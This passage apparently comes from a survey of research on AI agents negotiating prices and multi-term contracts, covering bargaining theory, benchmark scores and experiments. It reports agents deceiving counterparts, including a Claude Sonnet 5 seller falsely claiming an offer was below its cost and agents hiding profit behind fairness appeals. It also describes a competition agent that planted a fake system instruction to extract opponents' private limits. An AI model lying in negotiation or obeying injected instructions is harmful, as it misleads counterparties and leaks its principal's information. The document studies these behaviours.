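The deal rates are far above the 1983 bidders' 56% because the program does not play an equilibrium strategy. It tends to move toward its limit as the talks go on, so a patient agent can usually get a deal. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best strategy against this program would earn. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 77% and 76% of that amount, and GPT-5.4 about 59%. That amount is a fairer target than 100% of the surplus, but it applies only to the simulator and could be a poor guide to bargaining with people.

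Zhang and colleagues also used the evaluator's knowledge to test how much the hidden information hurt each agent's results. In one condition they told the agent the exact probability of each hidden type, given the conversation so far, and in another they told it the true type. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap to the best strategy, but the true type closed the rest and put the model ahead. Grok 4.20 also matched the best strategy once it knew the true type. For GPT-4o-mini, both kinds of help together closed about 2% of a much larger gap. A test that showed agents their opponents' limits would therefore overstate how well the stronger models bargain when those limits are hidden, but would hardly change the result for the weakest one.

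The agents were poor at learning about an opponent while they bargained. Over ten rounds, the frontier models' beliefs didn't get more accurate, and some got less accurate. All thirteen models earned less when the program's messages contained honest hints about its stance than when the hints were muted. The difference was at most about six percentage points of surplus, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to agents conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to pressure.

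They also repeated the test on eleven of the models, using prices based on real Amazon products. The bargaining ranges became much narrower relative to the prices an agent could propose, but the ranking by surplus barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So using invented prices had little effect on the ranking, at least when the opponent stayed the same.

### What happens when agents learn the limits

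The most direct test of whether hidden limits matter is to change only what the agents know. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the experiments, copies of the same model played every role. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also received a coarse clue about the others, and at the highest level, it knew everyone's exact values.

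One of their settings extends Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid model to three buyers and three sellers. A program matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The coarse clue was how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

Nine of the ten models realised less of the possible surplus when the agents knew the exact values than when they knew only the rankings. Claude Opus 5.5's share fell from 94.6% with rankings to 64.1% with exact values, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. GPT-5.1's fell less, from 98.9% to 91.0%. Revealing limits therefore doesn't always make a market easier for agents. These figures don't measure the effect of hiding everything, because the agents still knew the rankings when exact values were hidden.

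In every model's auctions, the bids and asks still paired traders who could have produced more than 99% of the possible surplus, but too many bids were below the asks. With exact values, all ten models set asks further above cost as sellers, and nine of them bid further below their value as buyers. If both sides of the bicycle sale know that the limits are $100 and $60, the buyer may bid $65 and the seller ask $95 because each wants most of the $40. Any price from $60 to $100 would work if both named it, but they have one attempt and no way to agree on a price beforehand. The losses were greatest where the margins were wide and the traders had the most surplus to divide.

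The amount of disclosure also affected which models scored best. Erdogan and colleagues give exact or rounded auction results for five models in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lowest of the five with rankings (93.6%) and highest with exact values (92.0%). Scores with rankings were close together, so the order changed mainly because the other four fell further. Each score measures a whole market run by one model, not that model's ability to get a good price from a rival. But the losses were not limited to self-play. When one model ran the buyers and another ran the sellers, all six combinations tested scored 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points lower with exact values.

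The result was different when one buyer and one seller alternated price offers. The coarse clue here was only that a bargaining range existed. With up to six messages, exact information raised Grok 4.7's deal rate from 80% to 100% but made the deals very lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal from 0 to 1 by how evenly it divides the surplus, and Grok's average fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A score of 0.17 corresponds to a split of about 96% to 4%, or a price near $98 or $62 for the bicycle. The side that made the first offer usually got the larger part. As a seller, Grok took 98.7% of the surplus when it went first and 17.4% when it went second.

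These experiments fit the theory's prediction that hidden limits mainly prevent deals with small gains. When the bargaining range was narrow, exact information improved the scores of all six mixed pairs of models, by between 8 and 78 points. When the range was wide, exact information lowered the scores of the three pairs that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 points. Each group contained only five combinations of cost and value, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

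In a third setting, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently, and the coarse clue was the other side's order of preference. With two kinds of goods, revealing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, because agents used the information to demand trades that were better for themselves but worse for the pair. Claude Sonnet 5's gains, however, rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, revealing exact values helped nine of the ten models. Longer talks could make up for some of the missing information. Extending them from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when values were hidden, but by only 2.8 points when the agents knew them from the start.

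Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that would have lost it money in 13 of 180 price negotiations where agents lacked exact information about each other's limits, and in none of the 90 where they had it. In 11 of the 13 cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its own written explanation. One buyer with a limit of $41.40 accepted a price of $55 while noting that it would lose $13.60. The software blocked these deals and recorded them as disagreements, so the score alone doesn't distinguish these serious mistakes from cautious refusals.

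When limits are hidden, agents can also lie about them. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of $26.60. The buyer offered $25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had written in its private notes that it would make a profit of $2.60. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably a little above $25 and made a final offer of $26. The seller repeated the lie and refused, giving up a profit of $3.60. Both agents knew that limits could be anywhere from $20 to $100. With limits in that range, Chatterjee and Samuelson's bidders would have missed any deal worth less than $20, so this one, worth $4.20, might have failed even without the lie.

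## What do repeated rounds and conversation add to bids?

A benchmark can have repeated rounds without conversation, or the reverse. The bargaining test by Deng and colleagues, for example, has unlimited rounds but no free text. Extra rounds give agents time to find a deal and make the price depend less on who makes the last offer. In the most direct comparison so far, messages between agents added little to joint surplus, though for some models they changed how it was divided. Messages also allow some tactics that are impossible in a test without text.

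### The power of the last offer

Suppose the bicycle buyer and seller know each other's limits, $100 and $60, and take turns naming a price for the other to accept or refuse. Each round of delay reduces the remaining gains by a tenth, a discount factor of 0.9. If the last round ends without a deal, both get nothing.

With one round, a seller who goes first can ask for $100, and the buyer gains nothing by refusing. With two rounds, the buyer can refuse and then make the last offer, taking all $40 of the surplus, which is worth $36 after the delay. The seller therefore has to offer the buyer $36 at the start and keeps $4, or 0.10 of the surplus. With three rounds, a buyer who refuses becomes the first proposer in a two-round negotiation and can expect 0.10 of the surplus, worth 0.09 after the delay. The seller offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91. In general, if the first proposer gets a share s, adding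 one round changes that share to 1 − 0.9s.

| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share | Price if the seller goes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | $100.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | $64.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | $96.40 |
| 4 | 0.18 | $67.24 |
| 10 | 0.34 | $73.71 |
| 11 | 0.69 | $87.66 |
| No limit | 0.53 | $81.05 |

Ariel Rubinstein solved the case with no limit on rounds in 1982. Without a last round, the negotiation after a refusal is the same as the one before it, with the roles swapped. The first proposer's share s must therefore satisfy s = 1 − 0.9s, which gives 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The first proposer keeps a small advantage because the other side would lose by waiting.

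Going from three rounds to four lowers the price by about $29, although the bicycle, the limits and the cost of delay are the same. If sellers made the first offer, a researcher who allowed three rounds would conclude that sellers bargain better than buyers, and one who allowed four would conclude the opposite, but only the cut-off would have changed. Adding a round shifts 73% of the surplus in a three-round negotiation, 35% in a ten-round one and 12% in a twenty-round one. If delay costs nothing, the effect never fades, and whoever makes the last offer can hold out for the whole surplus however long the talks are.

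This may partly explain why Grok 4.7 did so much better as a seller when it went first in Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, which allowed up to six messages. Nobody could accept an offer made in the sixth message, so the side that went first probably also made the last useful offer. Grok's large share may therefore reflect the six-message limit as much as its bargaining skill.

### Agents that do not reason backwards

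The calculation assumes that both sides reason backward from the last round to the first, and that each expects the other to do the same. Agents that don't reason this way may agree on a price near the middle regardless of who makes the last offer. A short horizon then affects the price less, but agents that search for a price by trial and error can run out of rounds before they find one.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu studied agents in such a game. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a short message attached. Both know how much value each side loses per round of delay, which ranges from 10% to 60%. Each of nine models from OpenAI,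 Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself 240 times.

In theory, two rounds are always enough. When the buyer goes first, it proposes a contract that fits its own demand and that the other type of buyer wouldn't want to propose, so the seller learns the buyer's type and accepts. When the seller goes first, it makes an offer that suits a high-demand buyer. A high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. The predicted average over all conditions is 1.25 rounds.

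The agents took 2.98 rounds on average and made a deal in 98.9% of negotiations. They realised 95.4% of the possible joint surplus if delay is ignored. After Liang and Xu subtracted the loss from delay, 66.2% was left, compared with 96.4% for the theoretical solution. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither buyer.

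The more capable models bargained for longer and realised more of the surplus, before subtracting the cost of delay. The three most capable averaged 3.25 rounds and realised 98.9% of the surplus, while the three least capable averaged 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0%. The three least capable also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, which the three most capable never did.

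Penalizing delay can greatly change a model's ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the best models when scores ignored delay (98.7%) but came last when they counted it (50.8%). A round between two agents takes seconds, so the score that ignores delay is probably more relevant to most firms, unless a person has to approve each offer.

The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When waiting cost the buyer 60% per round and the seller 10%, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. With the costs reversed, it should have received 91% but got 71%. So the agents took patience into account, but much less than they would have by reasoning backwards.

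Going first made little difference, although the prompts told every agent that the proposer gets the larger share. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. If both sides knew the level of demand, perfect backward reasoning over ten rounds would also produce a small difference, giving the buyer about 42% going first and 46% going second, averaged over the study's four combinations of patience. The small observed difference is therefore not strong evidence that the agents failed to reason backward.

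In theory, a bargainer gains from being known as patient. Liang and Xu tested this by telling both agents that the buyer loses more from delay than its principal really does. When the principal's true loss was 10% per round, five of the nine models earned more for it as buyers if the prompt exaggerated that loss. Depending on the model, they made more deals, got better terms or finished sooner. When the models were sellers, none gained on average from the same exaggeration.

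Ten rounds were enough for these agents, since only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations reached the limit without a deal. Even when Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay, the agents needed 4.02 rounds on average, compared with 3.39 when both sides lost 10% per round. But they rarely accepted the first offer, doing so in 8.5% of negotiations with the penalty and 4.3% without it. A take-it-or-leave-it test would therefore leave out most of what these agents do, although agents that knew they had only one round might accept more readily.

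People also benefit when they can make more than one offer. In *Experimental Evidence on Semi-structured Bargaining with Private Information* (Comola and Fafchamps, 2021), people traded varied goods whose value to each person was private. They realised far more of the possible surplus by bargaining than through a sealed-bid auction.

### When cheap talk can matter

Every buyer would like the seller to believe that the buyer's limit is low. If buyers can say so without penalty, those with high limits will say it as readily as those with low ones, and the seller learns nothing. Economists therefore long doubted that such claims, known as cheap talk, could affect a negotiation over price.

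Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found an exception in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989). In their model, the buyer and seller each say whether they are keen to trade before they submit sealed bids, and the talks may end if neither sounds keen. Sounding keen leads to a worse price but makes the two more likely to negotiate.

Suppose the bicycle seller charges $80 to buyers who sound keen and $70 to buyers who sound reluctant, but walks away from half of the reluctant ones. A buyer with a $100 limit gains $20 by sounding keen and an average of $15 by sounding reluctant. A buyer with an $85 limit gains $5 by sounding keen and an average of $7.50 by sounding reluctant. Buyers with limits above $90 do better by sounding keen and the others by sounding reluctant, so the seller can learn from the message which group a buyer is in, even though the message costs nothing to send.

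Talk can therefore matter when it affects whether the parties keep negotiating as well as what price they get. In many tests, agents have no alternative deal to pursue and lose nothing by continuing, so this reason for messages to be informative is missing.

### People do better than the theory allows

People who talk before bidding can realise more than 84% of the possible surplus, the theoretical limit for sealed bids with evenly spread values. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, had people play the sealed-bid game of Chatterjee and Samuelson with and without a conversation beforehand. Those who talked realised more surplus than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman report in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* that people who communicated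 first in a related experiment realised 98% of the possible surplus.

Valley and colleagues found that the pairs did this by agreeing on a single price and both writing it down. The bicycle buyer with an $80 limit and the seller with a $60 minimum, who fail to trade in the sealed-bid equilibrium, could do the same by agreeing on $70. Neither would then have a reason to write anything else, because a lower bid or a higher ask would lose the sale. Such an agreement could also have helped the well-informed agents in the auctions of Erdogan and colleagues.

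Typed messages may help less than meeting in person. *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) used the same game with values from 0 to 100 and an online chat. Pairs realised 73% of the possible surplus without chat, 81% when they chatted before learning their own values, and 70% when they chatted after learning them. An agent with instructions from its principal would also chat after learning its values. Each figure comes from one session with 18 or 20 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

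The late chats revealed something about the traders' values, but the information didn't help them trade. Sellers apparently used it to demand more. With chat, they asked about 14 cents more for every extra dollar the item was worth to the buyer, while without chat the buyer's value had no effect on the asking price.

*Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) used a version in which the seller's cost is 10 or 70 and the buyer's value is 30 or 90, so that even selfish traders could in theory make every worthwhile deal. Talking face to face increased the surplus but not to the maximum, because some traders lied about their cost or value and then failed to agree.

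### The same negotiations without messages

Liang and Xu repeated all 2,160 of their negotiations without messages. The agents could still make up to ten rounds of offers, so the comparison separates the effect of language from that of repeated rounds. Without messages, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the share of joint surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and the average length rose from 2.98 to 3.15 rounds. The buyer's average share changed little, from 53.5% to 54.8%, because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

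| Model | Joint surplus with messages | Joint surplus with offers only | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share with offers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 92.9% | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8% | 100.0% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 98.9% | 51.4% | 45.9% |
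| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 97.1% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.1% | 85.7% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8% | 91.4% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

The three most capable models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) always reached a deal with or without messages, and removing messages lowered their joint surplus by at most 1.2 points. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B each lost about 10 points. The rank correlation between joint surplus with and without messages is 0.95, so a researcher choosing a model for the value it creates would get almost the same ranking from offers alone.

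For the split, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.48, mainly because GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini gave buyers much more when they couldn't send messages. Messages apparently helped those models' sellers, but for the two Gemini 3 models they helped buyers. Liang and Xu found no statistically detectable change in the split for the other five models.

This is good evidence that removing language does not badly distort the results, at least for deal rate and joint surplus. It also suggests that a model's tendency to favour buyers or sellers does not come mainly from its wording, since Qwen3-Max gave the buyer about 91% in both versions. But the agents had little to discuss in this game. The prompts supplied all the formulas, the buyer's level of demand was the only secret, there were no product details to ask about, and an agent that walked away got nothing.

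Every model in this comparison bargained with a copy of itself, so both sides shared any persuasive habits. Results can be quite different against other providers' models. With messages allowed, Gemini 3 Pro took 54% of the surplus as a buyer against itself and 67% against the other two flagship models. Liang and Xu did not repeat these mixed pairings with offers only, so messages might matter more between different models.

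Shah and colleagues compared people and models in *LLM Rationalis?* and found that people adapted to the situation, while models tended to fix on prices near one end of the bargaining range regardless of their bargaining strength. More capable models did no better, which conflicts with their clear advantage in the supply-chain study.

### Tactics that need text

Agents with different instructions can use language in very different ways. An MIT competition tested this by having participants from more than 40 countries write prompts for agents that then negotiated against each other. The results, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, cover more than 180,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The competition took place in February 2025,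 so the agents' models are now old.

Agents with warm, empathetic prompts generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, largely because they kept the other side talking and made more deals. Aggressive agents sometimes got better terms when they made a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it to care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain much. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to claim as much value as possible. It did well at both making deals and claiming value.

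These results suggest that style affects both the deal rate and the split, but they don't prove that warm language was the cause. The participants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents better advice about prices. A ruthless agent probably makes harsher offers as well as ruder comments. Running the same prompts with offers only would help to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the offers.

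The competition's results are compatible with the small effect of messages in the supply-chain study. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness. In the supply-chain game, both sides had poor alternatives, since neither got anything without a deal. The agents in that game also had standard instructions, which didn't encourage them to be charming or ruthless.

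Emotional tactics had already worked on earlier models. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, agents that pretended to be desperate increased their payoffs by 20% against GPT-4. That result may not hold for current models, since GPT-4 is long out of date. But Zhang and colleagues found that 2026 models still tended to concede too much when the program they faced sounded friendly.

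Some useful habits don't depend on conversation. NegoMate, the overall winner at MIT, analysed its goals, the value of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. An agent could do the same before a sealed bid, so a test that allows only offers could still reward good preparation.

However, it couldn't detect dishonest statements. Liang and Xu had a language model compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning. Of the turns it classified, the model flagged about 56% for appealing to fairness in public while reasoning selfishly in private, and about 14% for hiding profit.

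Text also exposes agents to attacks that have nothing to do with price. Another successful MIT agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the other side's model in an ordinary message. MIT Sloan reports that the agent sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. Some opponents complied, revealing their private information. An agent with this weakness could get a perfect score in a test that allows only numeric offers, but still reveal its principal's limit to an opponent that uses prompt injection.

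## What changes when a deal has terms besides price?

When a contract covers delivery, returns or other terms as well as price, the parties' choices affect the size of the surplus as well as how it is divided. Liu and colleagues added such terms to *AgenticPay* in November 2026, and the top score in the new version was less than half the top score in the February version. So much else changed between the versions that the drop doesn't show the effect of the extra terms. But in the revised test, agreements fell 33% to 43% short of the possible joint surplus, a kind of loss that the price-only version could not measure.

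### Fast delivery and free returns

Suppose a laptop is worth $1,000 to a buyer and costs a seller $800 to supply. Fast delivery would be worth another $60 to the buyer and cost the seller $20. Free returns would be worth $10 to the buyer and cost the seller $40.

The revised *AgenticPay* uses additive utilities. The buyer's surplus is the base value, plus the value of each agreed term, minus the price. The seller's surplus is the price, minus the base cost, minus the cost of each agreed term. For a price p, the two add up to

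(1,000 + value of terms − p) + (p − 800 − cost of terms) = 200 + value of terms − cost of terms.

The price cancels out of the joint surplus, as it did for the bicycle, but the terms change it. Fast delivery adds 60 − 20 = $40, and free returns reduce it by 40 − 10 = $30.

| Contract | Joint surplus | Price for an even split | Surplus for each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extras | $200 | $900 | $100 |
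| Fast delivery | $240 | $940 | $120 |
| Free returns | $170 | $925 | $85 |
| Both | $210 | $965 | $105 |

The $900 deal without extras is not Pareto-efficient, because both sides would prefer fast delivery at any price between $920 and $960. A price-only test would give the agents full marks for that deal.

The best contract isn't the one with the most extras, either. A buyer's agent that gets both extras for $940 has a surplus of $130, and the seller has $80. If the agent gave up free returns for a $20 discount, its surplus would rise to $140 and the seller's to $100. An agent that treats every concession from the seller as a win can therefore leave its principal worse off.

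Neither side can see this whole table. The buyer, for example, doesn't know what fast delivery costs the seller. But the buyer can learn about that cost by offering the seller a choice between two contracts that each leave the buyer with $100, such as $900 without extras or $960 with fast delivery. The seller earns $100 from the first and $140 from the second, so it will choose the second, and the buyer learns that fast delivery costs the seller less than $60. The buyer can then ask for a lower price.

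Additive utilities make scoring easy, because a program can find the best contract by checking each term separately. They also rule out interactions between terms, even though a long warranty may be worth less on a phone the buyer can return at any time.

### Two scores for one deal

Suppose the buyer and seller agree on $900 without extras in round 4. Both versions of *AgenticPay* award points for making a deal, for its quality and for efficiency, and then take off 1% for each round after the first.

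In the first version, these components were worth 30, 55 and 15 points, and quality depended on how close the price was to the middle of the bargaining range. A price of $900 is exactly in the middle of $800 to $1,000, so the deal gets all the points:

(30 + 55 × 1 + 15) × 0.99³ = 97.0.

In the revised version, the components are worth 10, 80 and 10 points, and quality depends on the surplus that the best contract would have produced. For an even split, it works out as the square of the share achieved, here (200/240)² = 0.694. The score is

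(10 + 80 × 0.694 + 10) × 0.99³ = 73.3.

The same agents with fast delivery at $940 would score 97.0. The new weights make no difference in this example, since a perfect deal gets all 100 points under either set of weights before the deduction for delay. All 23.7 points of the drop come from the new measure of quality. Squaring accounts for nearly half of the drop, since the deal would have scored 84.1 if quality were proportional to surplus.

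This overall score, the GlobalScore, measures how well the pair of agents did together, not how well either agent served its principal. In the first version, a deal that gave one side everything still earned 45 points before the deduction for delay. When Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play a busy professional buying from an aggressive seller, the average was 44.1, about what the formula gives for a completely one-sided deal, though the seller's principal would have been very pleased with the result. Separate buyer and seller scores record each side's result, but the GlobalScore is the headline figure.

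### Ten scenarios and one negotiable term

The February version has 111 tasks. In 31, agents practise basic bargaining. The other 80 combine ten business scenarios with eight arrangements of buyers, sellers and products. The scenarios range from buying a used smartphone ($350–$560) to buying a business ($80,000–$120,000), and also include a used car, a holiday rental, a home renovation and business software.

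The products varied, but the software recorded only price. The prompts required exactly one price offer in every turn, in a fixed format that the software could read. Agents could and did discuss other terms. In one negotiation over software, a buyer played by Alibaba's Qwen3-14B offered $8,000 for a three-year contract with dedicated support for 50 users, and the seller asked $9,600 for that package. The seller would have got the same score if it had dropped the support without changing the price.

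Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 86.9, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 82.2 and GPT-5.2 at 81.7. All three made a deal every time. Qwen3-14B scored 63.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5, largely because about 21% and 49% of their negotiations, respectively, ran out of time.

Capable models commonly close every deal when only price is at stake. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and haggle with suppliers over prices. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. Some models still got better prices than others. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the average bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%, while a buyer who accepted every opening quote would have kept 50%.

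The first *AgenticPay* did produce some useful findings about price bargaining. In nearly half of their failed negotiations, the two open models came within $5 of agreement but didn't make the last concession. Models also did better as sellers than as buyers. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer.

Scores varied by product even though price was the only term. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.4 on website development and 59.2 on the sale of a business. Each scenario had only eight tasks, and each model played each task once, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

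The high scores are also less impressive because buyers were prompted to finalise a deal only when the price seemed "reasonably balanced", and balanced prices raised the score. An agent could therefore score well by following its instructions, whether or not it could work out what the other side wanted.

### Contracts with several terms

The version Liu and colleagues posted on 16 November 2026 has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Agents look at product images, menus or routes and negotiate over terms such as lease length, return policy, delivery speed and packaging. According to their project page, agents propose or revise a complete contract on every turn, so they can no longer mention a term without committing to it.

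Of the five models compared, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest GlobalScore, 42.3. The others were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. Depending on the model, agreements fell 33% to 43% short of the joint surplus that the best contract would have produced. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both close to that maximum and fairly divided.

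The lost surplus is better evidence than the GlobalScore about the effect of leaving out terms other than price. When one buyer and one seller agree on one product, any loss must come from those terms. In tasks with several products or traders, some of the loss could come from choosing the wrong product or partner.

The percentage lost depends on how much the extra terms are worth compared with the rest of the deal. The $900 laptop deal without extras loses 17% of the possible surplus. If the buyer valued the laptop at only $820, the base surplus would be $20 and the best contract would yield $60, so the same omission would lose 67%. Comparing the 33% to 43% with the result of a simple program that ignores the extra terms would show whether the models handled those terms well or badly.

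Perfect agents might not reach 100% either, for the same reason as Chatterjee and Samuelson's bidders. For example, a seller might exaggerate the cost of fast delivery to charge more for it, and the buyer might then decide to do without it.

### Why the two top scores can't be compared

The score fell from 86.9 to 42.3, but the two versions have no model in common, so nobody can calculate how much the same model's score would have changed. The fall therefore doesn't show that simple tests make agents look twice as good as they are. Weaker models are an unlikely explanation for it, since the newer benchmark's models mostly come from later generations.

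The new weights of 10, 80 and 10 slightly lower the scores of good deals. Claude Opus 4.5 closed every deal in the first version, in an average of 3.7 rounds, so its score of 86.9 implies an average quality of about 0.8. The same deals would have scored about 82 with the new weights. The drop is larger for poor deals, and a deal with zero quality now gets 20 points instead of 45.

Measuring quality against the best contract has a much larger effect. If agents lost 33% to 43% of the surplus in every deal, split the rest evenly and closed in round 4, they would score between about 45 and 54. Without the squaring, the same deals would score between about 64 and 71. The agents therefore realised more than 42% of the available value, even though they scored 42.3 out of 100.

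The tasks and prompts changed too. The revised test adds images, so an agent can lose points by misreading a picture, which has little to do with bargaining. Having more buyers and sellers raises scores in one version and lowers them in the other.

Random variation cannot plausibly explain a 44.6-point gap. In February, each model played every task once. In the revision, Liu and colleagues repeated all 160 tasks with three random seeds per model, and the main results are within one standard deviation of the three-run averages.

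An appendix evaluates the agents with other metrics and utility functions. One metric counts failed and invalid deals as zero, so it gives a lower average joint surplus than the 57% to 67% that agreements retained. These checks help show how much the results depend on the chosen formula, but they don't make the two versions comparable, because they include neither the February models nor the February tasks. A clean test would give the same models the same products twice, first with the extra terms fixed and then with them open to negotiation.

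Newer models have also superseded the five in the revision. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, appear in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments but not in the published *AgenticPay* results. Liu and colleagues' project page lists the same five models and the same top score of 42.3, so that score is out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do.

### Taking a larger share of a smaller surplus

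Agents sometimes deliberately pass up a deal with a larger total gain to get more for themselves. Erdogan and colleagues studied this with two agents who swap goods without money. Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 45 per unit and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5. If they exchange three units of X for three of Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300. But A can demand all three of B's units of Y for a single X. A then gains 120 and B gains 80, so the total falls to 200. B should still accept if the alternative is no trade.

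Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain while reducing both the other side's gain and the total. When agent B had the greater opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation if the agents knew only each other's order of preference, and 1.50 if they knew each other's exact values. With exact values, B's gain as a share of the maximum total rose by 11.1 percentage points, and agent A's fell by 22.5.

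A price would remove much of this conflict. In the example, B could pay A 110 for the full exchange, leaving A with 140 and B with 160, and both would prefer that to A's demand. So although price only divides the surplus, it can make the best contract acceptable to a party that would otherwise hold out for a worse one. Negotiators can't settle disagreements this way in tests such as *Deal or No Deal?*, which have several goods but no price.

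Finding a good exchange seems to be easy for some models once they know both sides' preferences. For each of four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave a third copy both traders' exact values and told it to propose the trade with the highest total gain, which the traders could only accept or refuse. The total gains were close to the maximum. Traders who had the same information but bargained directly did worse than traders who knew only the order of preference. A low joint surplus therefore doesn't prove that a model can't work out the best contract, because the agents may have competed too hard over their shares.

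With only two kinds of goods, the best trade was also easy to find, since each side could hand over everything it had more of. With ten kinds, that rule achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some of those transfers took more value from the giver than they added for the receiver. GPT-5.1 achieved 63.8% of the maximum when it knew the other side's order of preference and 80.4% when it knew the exact values.

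### Training sellers on longer contracts

A score for one side doesn't show whether a seller improved the contract or took more of the buyer's share. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, measured both. Their contracts have seven to ten terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, such as price, but on others they have their own preferred options and care about them to different degrees, so each can give way on what matters less to it. In one car negotiation, the buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with a premium interior, and the seller accepted that price provided the buyer also took a service plan and accessories.

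The sellers were four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the seller's own utility. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. Every seller then faced the same 1,152 negotiations, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra as buyers. The table shows how training changed the outcome for three of the sizes, in negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

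| Seller | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 billion parameters, low learning rate | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion, low | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion, low | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion, high | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion, high | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, high | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

The two 31-billion-parameter sellers, one trained with a low learning rate and the other with a high one, improved by almost the same amount for their principals. With the low rate, nearly all of that improvement was value taken from the buyer, and the change in the two sides' combined value was too small to distinguish from zero. With the high rate, about half of the improvement was new value. A marketplace operator should care about this difference even if a seller's principal might not.

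Each version was trained only once, so the difference between learning rates could be partly due to chance. The joint figures are sums of two utilities measured on separate scales, which makes them less meaningful than sums of dollars. The agents had no outside option, so the test couldn't show whether a seller would refuse a bad contract.

The trained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.601 on a scale where a failed deal counts as −0.3, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. The small model scored 0.525 even before this training, so the large general-purpose models had no clear advantage over it on these contracts.

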